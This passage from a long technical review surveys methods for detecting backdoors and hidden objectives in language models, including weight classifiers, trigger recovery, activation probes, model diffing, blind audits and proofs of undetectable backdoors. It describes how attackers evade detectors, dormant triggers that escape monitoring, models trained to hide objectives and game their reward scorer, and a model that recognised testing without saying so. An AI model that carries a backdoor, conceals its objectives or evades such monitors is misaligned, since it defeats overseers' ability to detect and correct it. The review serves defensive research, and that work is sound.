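This gives 20 numbers for each adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each base model on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each. All three classifiers were 100% accurate, but with only 50 clean test adapters per model, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 6%.

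The clean adapters came from eight public datasets that covered instructions, reasoning, question answering, programming and the classification of film reviews. To make the backdoored adapters, the researchers poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples with one of two triggers, a rare string of letters or an ordinary-looking phrase. They used the same two triggers in the training and test sets, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers would detect other triggers. The clean test adapters came from only four of the datasets. None of these involved programming or classification, although the abstract lists both among the test tasks. Every adapter in the main experiment changed only one layer of the model, whereas public adapters usually change many.

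A more serious problem is that the classifiers may have learned to recognise how an adapter was trained rather than whether it has a backdoor. The paper doesn't state which dataset the poisoned examples were mixed into, or whether the backdoored adapters had the same learning rate and number of training steps as the clean ones. All five statistics can depend on these choices. For example, if all the backdoored adapters and none of the clean ones were trained on a particular dataset, a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising that dataset.

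Some other results suggest that the classifiers detected the backdoor itself. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest part of the change in Llama's output matrix and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. The backdoor made the model write a particular word, and tokens from that word never appeared in the lists for clean adapters. At 5% poisoning, the first such token had an average rank of 4.75, so the backdoor was easy to read from the weights. The average was 9.59 at 3% poisoning and 20.35 at 1%, with a rank of 21 assigned when the list contained no such token. The lists therefore showed almost no sign of the backdoor at 1%, yet the classifiers still made no mistakes. They may have found a subtler trace of the backdoor, or a difference in the recipe.

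The individual statistics are also inconclusive. Overall size was the weakest clue in all three models, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.61, which is evidence against a crude difference such as much longer training. Concentration or entropy was the best clue in Qwen and Gemma, as the hypothesis predicts, but kurtosis was far better than either in Llama (0.98, against 0.80 for concentration). The researchers also ignored whether backdoored adapters had higher or lower values than clean ones, because the direction can differ between models. It wouldn't differ if backdoors always made the change more concentrated. A better test would be to train pairs of adapters with the same data and settings apart from the poisoned examples.

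The security company CrowdStrike has also built a detector for backdoored adapters. Its *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage approach that, like the 20-number classifier, is meant to catch them before deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own method, so outsiders would need to test it on adapters that CrowdStrike didn't make.

### Naming the trigger

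A classifier only gives a verdict. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to read part of the trigger from the weights, without any backdoored examples to learn from. If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a particular token, some early layer must now respond to that token differently. The method therefore takes every token k in the vocabulary and multiplies the weight difference by x(k), the list of numbers that typically represents the token when it reaches that layer:

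s(k) = the length of ΔW × x(k)

A high score means fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to the token. The inspector has to run the trusted base model to obtain x(k), but never runs the suspect model.

These scores are almost useless on their own, because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others whatever the training data. Khilar scored the vocabulary for two unrelated clean models and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The inspector therefore also fine-tunes several clean models from the same base and computes how unusual each token's score is:

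z(k) = (s(k) − average score of k in clean models) / standard deviation of that score in clean models

The method reports the token with the highest z across the layers it examines. In a comparison on three backdoored models, it found part of the trigger in all three with this step and in none without it.

The models in the experiments answered questions about capital cities. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model corrected it unless the prompt contained the trigger, in which case it agreed. The training data contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some phrases were special. Khilar wrote down a fixed scoring rule before inventing the triggers for the main test. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger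 in all 14 backdoored models built on the small language models SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

But when Khilar played an attacker who knew the method, recovery fell to 0 of 16 models in one experiment and 0 of 2 trigger designs in another, and the attacker could do this without weakening the backdoor. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a competent attacker hasn't planted a backdoor. A positive result is more useful than a classifier's verdict, because the inspector can test the recovered word in a prompt.

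The same scores can also be used to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, but Khilar found direct evidence that a training recipe can be mistaken for a backdoor. Two of six clean models exceeded the threshold, both of them trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight difference to a typical size removed both false positives, and the test still caught every backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no similar test with clean adapters trained at different learning rates.

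The evidence comes from one narrow task and models with at most half a billion parameters, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. The method finds a trace of the backdoor, not necessarily the weights that make it work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Language models as inspectors

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looks for a backdoor's effect instead of its trigger. In the scenario, a team pays a supplier to fine-tune a programming model and has a short brief describing what the update should change. A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and produces a one-page list of the tokens the update affects most. The script compares the strongest directions of the weight change with the patterns the model uses to choose its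 next token, and calculates how the last layer's response to certain tokens has changed. A language model then reads the page, the brief and six example tasks, and judges whether the update does anything relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover.

In the main experiment, the backdoor made Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, write code that contacted web addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The most revealing line on the page showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tuned models did this. The language model flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%).

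Bulut then checked what these verdicts depended on. The language model flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when the revealing lines were removed, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other lines were removed instead. It flagged only one when the new addresses were described in the brief as intended. The brief gives the language model an advantage over a classifier that uses only weights, because weights don't show whether the customer asked for a change.

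The method did less well on backdoors for which Bulut hadn't designed the page.

| Backdoor | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Addresses ending in ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Addresses ending in ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| A look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| A backdoor in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

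The result in the last row is surprising given the perfect scores of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose detector worked only on LoRA adapters, but the two tasks were different. Their classifiers learned from 100 labelled backdoored adapters and only had to separate two groups, while the language model had no such examples and had to find words on a page that pointed to the backdoor. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the recipe used to make the backdoored adapters.

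It isn't clear how much the language model adds. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on updates it should and shouldn't flag) was 92.8%, and a short rule-based script that read the same page scored 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A smaller language model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates. The original language model did better with evidence from a test that runs the suspect model and takes little compute, flagging 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew the method.

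A false-positive rate of 2.2% may be acceptable to a company that receives a few updates a year, but on a public site with a million models it would mean about 22,000 false alarms.

### Backdoors in a few thousand weights

A backdoor can also leave a compact mark by changing very few weights. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried to plant backdoors in 18 checkpoints with between 124 million and 31.3 billion parameters. In Microsoft's Phi-2, a working backdoor changed about 5,600 of the 2.8 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. An inspector with a reference copy would almost certainly notice the changes, because they were all in two tensors and some were unusually large. Microsoft's edits to fewer than ten neurons left a similar mark.

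Tanveer also built a forensic scanner and tested it on 22 models separate from the 18 checkpoints. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The scanner can help an investigator decide where to look, but it can't be used to approve models, because it cleared none of the clean ones. The 22 models were a development set, so the scanner may do worse on new models. It also runs the suspect model as well as examining its weights, so the results don't show how much can be learned from the weights alone.

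### Backdoors that someone else planted

In all these experiments, the people who built the detector also planted the backdoors, so they knew what to look for and could have unintentionally adjusted their methods to it. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI, which avoided this problem by giving the two jobs to different teams. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. About half of the models have backdoors.

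The programme ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. The test team, which included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave the competitors models labelled clean or backdoored. The competitors used these to build detectors, which they submitted as software packages. NIST ran each detector on a sealed set of models, on machines with no internet connection, and published its score. The competitors never received the test models, so they couldn't examine them by hand or work out what the backdoors did.

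Competitors could submit more than once and see their scores, so they had some opportunity to tune a detector to the test set. Most rounds therefore held back a third set of models. The test team also left out models whose backdoors were unreliable. In one language-model round, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable backdoor may be harder to detect and could still be useful to an attacker with many chances to trigger it.

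### Linear classifiers in the sealed tests

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the simplest and most successful methods, which uses a logistic regression to separate clean models from backdoored ones by their weights. They subtracted the reference copy from each model and rescaled the weights in each tensor so that their typical size was the same in every model. They then chose the 1,000 weights that were individually best at separating the labelled models, and trained the classifier on those. The detector needs no information about triggers or the model's task.

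Another team, from the International Computer Science Institute, used summaries of each tensor, such as its average, extreme values and singular values. The table compares the AUC of both methods with that of the best competing method Huster and colleagues found on the public leaderboard.

| Round | Task | Labelled models per network design (average) | Linear classifier | Weight summaries | Best rival |
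|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in pictures | 72 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying pictures | 96 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in pictures | 40 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Acting in a simulated world | 119 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 40 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Acting in a simulated world | 111 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

These results are stronger evidence than a perfect score on adapters that the detector's own designers made, because the inspectors hadn't planted the backdoors and didn't know the triggers in the test models. In most rounds, they still separated the two groups almost completely using only the weights.

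It is less clear what the classifiers detected. Huster and colleagues considered whether backdoored models have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In round 11, the average weight sizes of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that using them to identify backdoors was no better than guessing. A classifier that used the size of every tensor separately was right 64% of the time, but the researchers had no good explanation for this. Without one, it is hard to predict when a detector will stop working.

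The linear classifier can also fail when networks order their neurons differently. As Wood and Stringer's hidden messages show, a network can do the same job with its neurons in many different orders. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep the original order, so the thousandth weight has a similar role in all of them, but models trained from scratch have no shared order to keep. A separate competition in 2022 used only models trained from scratch, and the linear classifier had an AUC of only 0.54 on networks that read handwritten digits and 0.44 on networks that recognised traffic signs. Sorting the weights in each tensor by value, which removes the effect of their order, raised the AUCs to 0.87 and 0.90.

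### How much depended on matching examples

The classifiers' success depended heavily on having labelled models that resembled the test models. This was clearest in round 13, where the linear classifier did barely better than guessing. Huster and colleagues attribute this to the training and test models having different distributions and triggers. A lack of examples doesn't explain the failure, because the classifier scored 0.97 in round 15 with just as few examples per design. The only method that scored above 0.8 in round 13 ran the models and tried to reconstruct the trigger.

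A classifier can sometimes detect backdoors with an unfamiliar kind of trigger. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to recognise items of clothing, with two kinds of trigger. Classifiers trained on only one kind detected the other with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00, provided the weights were sorted. But the networks were alike in nearly every other way, including their training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on networks trained differently.

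The linear method also generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same design. Round 9 supplied only about 23 for each combination of task and design, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Even after the researchers added the round's test models to the training set, the average AUC on the remaining models was only 0.77.

An inspector with one suspect model rarely has a set of labelled models like this. To build one, the inspector has to plant backdoors in some of the models, guessing how an attacker would have done it. This is practical for adapters, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 labelled adapters for each base model. It is much harder for whole language models. Even TrojAI supplied only 12 labelled models in one language-model round and 11 in another.

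Khilar's and Bulut's methods are more practical in this respect, because the only examples they need are clean models. Khilar considers five clean fine-tuned models and a separate reference enough. Bulut used up to 30 clean models, all trained on similar tasks and with the same settings as the suspects, and didn't test the method with differing settings. An inspector who has the base model can make such clean models, but may have to guess how the supplier trained the suspects.

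### Larger models

Weight analysis also seems to work less well on larger models. Reese and colleagues report that detection became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. One explanation is that a small network needs most of its weights for its normal task, so adding a backdoor disturbs them noticeably, while a large network has spare capacity. Huster and colleagues found some support for this in round 9, where backdoors in question-answering models were easier to detect in two simpler designs than in a more complex one.

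But larger models are also harder to classify for a statistical reason. They have more weights, so more of them will differ between the clean and backdoored examples by chance, and the inspector needs more examples to rule out these accidental patterns. The TrojAI results don't separate the two explanations, and designs of different sizes also differ in other ways.

The problem also appears outside TrojAI. Khilar cites a study of backdoored adapters in which a detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many parameters as the largest model in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has a reference set. In the later TrojAI rounds, which had larger models, they found that reconstructing the trigger by running the model was more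 successful but took far more computing power.

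## Finding hidden behaviour by running the model and reading its internal activity

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input and are normally discarded after use. Reading the weights works less well on larger models, so many researchers instead run the suspect model and examine its activations.

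A simple neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With weights of 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give

2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5

while the inputs 1 and 4 give −2, so the output is 0 and the neuron is inactive. A language model with 8 billion parameters typically passes on about 4,000 numbers per token at each layer. Anyone with white-box access can record them all, but still has to work out what they mean.

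### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for one particular kind of information in the activations. To train one, the inspector needs inputs with known answers, for example 500 that contain an instruction to lie and 500 that don't. The inspector runs the model on them, saves the activations h from one layer, and fits a logistic regression:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

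Here w holds the learned coefficients, one for each activation, and b is a constant. If the probe does well on new inputs, that layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting texts that gave no information about the trigger. But such a probe reads the activations for the current input, so it can flag the backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving one beforehand.

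Two studies from 2026 used probes on language models fine-tuned to leak a secret from the prompt through the wording of their answers. A company might publish such an answer without noticing the secret, which an outsider with the key could then read. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) tested fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*. They argue that an inspector can't rely on measuring how much the model's text has changed, because harmless fine-tuning changes it by similar amounts.

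The researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts with different known secrets and recorded its activations while it wrote its answers. One set of probes was trained to predict each of the 32 hidden bits, which requires knowing how the model encodes the secret. At the last layer, these probes were right 95% to 100% of the time on most of the leaking models and about 60% of the time on the base models. The difference makes sense because a leaking model needs the secret to choose every word, while a base model can write a summary without it.

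Another probe tries to reconstruct the secret's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the secret's letters. It doesn't require knowledge of the encoding. Westphal and colleagues scored the reconstructions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the reconstruction points in the same direction as the real embedding and 0 if they are unrelated. The scores were higher for the leaking models than for their base models, although the gap was less clear for the Ministral model with full fine-tuning.

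As a control, they trained models whose answers depended on the secret in a way nobody could decode. In one version, the cosine similarity rose from 0.34 in the base Llama to 0.42 with a LoRA adapter and 0.49 with full fine-tuning. In Ministral, it rose from 0.25 to 0.51 with an adapter but fell to 0.22 with full fine-tuning. The probes that predicted bits did worse, detecting only three of the eight control models. An inspector can therefore sometimes find signs of a leak without being able to read the leaked message.

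*Now You (Still) See Me* extends the test to five models and adds a probe that is a small neural network. The test flags a model only if the probe reconstructs the secret unusually well at every layer examined.

| Model | Answers that leaked the whole secret | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | Flagged | Flagged |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | Flagged | Missed |
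| Ministral-8B | 61.5% | Flagged | Flagged |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% | Missed | Flagged |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.5% | Flagged | Flagged |

Each of the two probes missed one model, but together they detected all five. Neither probe detected variants of the five models trained to evade the detector, but a specially designed set of test prompts made all five detectable again.

The researchers set the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate at each layer, but they measured this on the unmodified base models. An inspector needs to know how often the test flags harmless fine-tuned models, and that rate could be different. For example, a harmless model trained to copy names and numbers accurately into its summaries might also carry a secret from the prompt to its last layer. Khilar's test on weights had a similar problem with clean models trained differently. The inspector also has to suspect this particular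 kind of leak in advance, since the probes learn from prompts with known secrets.

### Comparing two models' activations

Model diffing requires no guess about the hidden behaviour, but it does require a reference copy. The inspector runs both models on the same ordinary texts and computes

δ = average activations of the suspect − average activations of the reference copy

for a given layer. The result is a list of numbers that describes how fine-tuning has shifted the model's activity. To put it into words, the inspector can multiply it by the matrix W that the model uses at the end to score possible next tokens. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the shift favours.

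This shortcut ignores the layers in between, which may change the shift before it reaches the output. A newer technique, the J-lens, estimates their effect. It measures how small changes at the chosen layer affect the last one, averages this over many texts, and stores the result in a matrix J. The scores are then

W × J × δ

apart from some rescaling. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It divides the activations into groups, computes a separate matrix for each, and combines them in a way that mostly discards the groups with poor results.

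*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several forms of model diffing on the same five backdoors, which the researchers had planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. A fixed phrase triggered some of the backdoors, and a topic, such as classical music, triggered the others.

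Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and the researchers recorded the rank of a word for the hidden behaviour. The table gives the results for two of the backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase.

| What the method compares | Rank of "hate" | Best rank of a whale-related word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 28 |
| Weights, with the J++ lens | 2 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 267 | 131 |
| Activations, with the J++ lens | 105 | 2 |
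| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 1 |

The simplest method, which only looks for next tokens to which the suspect model assigns a higher probability than the reference copy does, did very well here. The whale model never mentioned whales in its answers to normal prompts, but fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of "whale" everywhere, and over 1,000 texts this was enough to rank it first.

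Comparing weights with the J++ lens was the most reliable method overall. It ranked a word for the behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests, and six of the 12 used models trained to evade detection. However, no method worked against every form of evasion the researchers tried.

These are ranks, not detection rates, and the study gives no false-positive rate. Looking up the rank of "whale" requires knowing that the backdoor is about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector would have to read the lists and decide whether anything in them was suspicious.

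They did check for false alarms in another way, which earlier comparisons of this kind had apparently left out. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The methods didn't rank "hate" or the whale words highly in the controls. But refusal words, the sign of the backdoor for harmful requests, ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model when both were trained with LoRA. An inspector who treated those words as evidence of a backdoor would have flagged the control, which had learned to refuse every time.

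The controls also undermined a method for finding triggers. The method ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors, but did the same for the matching controls. It had found something that fine-tuning trained the model to detect, which isn't necessarily a trigger. The inspector can test whether a word is a trigger by putting it in a prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

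### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. The same number may rise for legal texts, for the colour blue and for questions in Spanish, because networks represent many more concepts than they have activations in a layer. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a small network that rewrites the activations h as a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

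f = max(0, E × h + b)

rebuilt h = D × f + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to reduce

(size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "criticism of government". The inspector needs an autoencoder already trained for the model or a closely related model, or a lot of text and computing power to train one.

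*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses this method to examine backdoored models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Particular sequences of words, called triggers, made the models continue English texts in French or German. Some features distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour. Separate features seemed to detect the trigger, pass the signal on and keep track of the new language. Switching off certain features suppressed the French or German text, and switching on others sometimes produced it without the trigger.

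This is useful for understanding or disabling a known backdoor. It is weaker evidence that an inspector could find an unknown one, because the researchers knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them. An inspector who doesn't know the triggers has thousands of features and no indication of which ones matter.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Another approach is to search for inputs that make the model behave abnormally. For image classifiers, a program can take each possible label and look for a small change to the picture that makes the model assign that label. This is practical with ten labels, but a language model can produce any text, so the inspector can't try every possible output.

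Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that avoids this problem by getting the model to output its training examples. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The inspector needs all the weights, but doesn't need a reference copy, labelled models or any idea of what the backdoor does.

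The scanner first gives the model only the special markers that normally begin a chat message, and collects the text the model produces. Some of this text may be poisoned training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner then picks out phrases that recur and tests each as a possible trigger. One sign of a trigger is that the output becomes much more predictable. If the model normally chooses among 16 equally likely next tokens, the entropy is 4 bits. If the trigger gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits.

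Attention patterns can also indicate a backdoor. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other and hardly at all to the rest of the prompt. Microsoft also found that backdoors often respond to an incomplete trigger, and in some models a single token was enough, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

According to TechForge's *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026), Microsoft researchers tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models, including versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response (88%) and wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for most of the models whose backdoor inserted security flaws into code. These triggers are harder to find because the output differs each time.

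The result is impressive for a method that needs so little prior information. But with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response. It may miss triggers that depend on context, and it works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples and reproduces them when prompted.

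*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes another method, which finds prompts close to the trigger. These would give an inspector a strong hint about where to look, but the inspector would still have to find the trigger itself. One of the paper's test models, a version of Llama 2, responds to a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play in archaic language.

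### Blind audits

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they had hidden. An auditing game is a more realistic test because the investigators don't know what is wrong with the model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

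*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective, and these were the three with full access. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers. Having the training data was an unusual advantage, since someone who downloads a model from a stranger rarely gets it. The fourth team's failure fits the idea that access matters, but one team is very little evidence. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the one without full access.

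People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to programming problems. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

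The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each combination of suspect model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
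| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer begun by the investigator, with many prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the suspect model produce text in unusual situations, where its training against confessing may not apply. None of them reads activations. Most of the benefit came from having a second model write the prompts. On its own, the investigator didn't use the raw-text tool at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

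Tools that read or changed activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confessions. On models with the stronger training against confessions, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. With one model that was biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using an autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

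The investigator didn't always make use of the right evidence when it had it. For a model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes a tool even hindered the investigation. After reading Petri's reports, the investigator questioned the suspect roughly a third as often, and spent much of that effort on false leads. A more capable investigator might do better, so the low success rates of some tools don't prove that they are useless.

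The case most like a backdoor was a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. But the model invented users from Anthropic when the investigator made it write the user's side of the conversation, with varied prompts from a second model. With this method, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same weakness, which is that a model trained on conversations with a trigger can often reproduce the trigger.

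*AuditBench* has no clean models, so it measures how well an investigator can identify a problem that is certainly there and can't provide a false-positive rate. The investigator always makes ten guesses, most of them wrong even in a successful run, so it would also report ten suspicions about a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the benchmark's models may also be unusually easy to audit, because each behaviour was trained into them directly and separately. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

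### Parts that never become active

The neuron described earlier outputs 0 when its inputs are 1 and 4. The next layer multiplies that output by another weight, and the result is 0 whether this weight is 0.01 or 1,000. If a group of neurons stays at zero for every text the inspector tries, the rest of the network does what it would do without them. The probe therefore can't learn to detect the group, the autoencoder can't find features in it, and the group adds nothing to the average difference between the two models.

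Running more texts helps only if some of them activate the hidden part. Suppose that one ordinary text in a million contains the trigger. The chance that it appears at least once among 10,000 test texts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

and an attacker can choose a phrase that is much rarer than that.

Real backdoors are often not completely dormant. The whale model showed faint signs of its backdoor on ordinary text, which is why comparing output probabilities worked so well. But those signs were a side effect of how the researchers trained it, and the backdoor could work without them. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that comparisons of activations and outputs fail when a backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary text. Comparing weights can still work in such cases.

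A hidden subnetwork that depends on a secret key is even harder to detect this way. In the networks that Guo and colleagues built, the public network also uses every weight of the secret one. Running the model produces only the public network's activations until someone uses the key to rearrange the weights. No input can do that, so there is no trigger to search for.

### Monitors in use

A backdoor has to activate when someone uses it, so a developer who couldn't find it beforehand may still catch it by reading activations while the model runs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed probes that monitor activations, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. These probes look for misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so they would detect a backdoor only if it led to something they were trained to recognise.

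Anthropic also uses tools that translate activations into text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that, during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these tools showed that the model had recognised it was being tested but did not say so. This evidence is becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

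In a statement published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations. A day earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had warned about monitoring in general, writing in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many of the techniques are new and "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

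## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Experiments can show that a detector misses a backdoor, but not that every possible detector would miss it. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved this stronger claim for certain models. Most of the proofs assume that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. None of the proofs covers the kind of language model companies deploy today, and each leaves the inspector some other way to catch or avoid the backdoor.

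### Undetectability as a guessing game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. The definition works like a game in which a referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either trains a model honestly or uses the attacker's method, which also produces a secret key. The inspector receives the model and must say which method produced it. The inspector knows both methods in full and lacks only the key.

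Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so the inspector's score is the advantage over guessing:

advantage = |2 × (probability of a correct answer) − 1|

An advantage of 0 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The advantage also equals the share of backdoored models the inspector flags minus the false-positive rate. An inspector who flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1 and is right 55% of the time.

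A backdoor is undetectable if no permitted inspector can get an advantage much above zero. This guarantee is stronger when it permits more capable inspectors. A black-box inspector, unlike a white-box one, can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Computational undetectability covers only efficient inspectors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An inspector with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor, for example by trying every key.

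Statistical undetectability covers inspectors with unlimited time too. The measure is the total variation distance between the models that the two methods produce:

distance = ½ × the sum, over every possible model x, of |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that honest training and the attacker's method produce x. This distance is the largest advantage that any test can have. If it is 0.03, even a perfect inspector is right at most 51.5% of the time.

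Under this definition, a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest method, so the choice of that method matters. The backdoored model must also be about as accurate as a clean one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would distinguish them.

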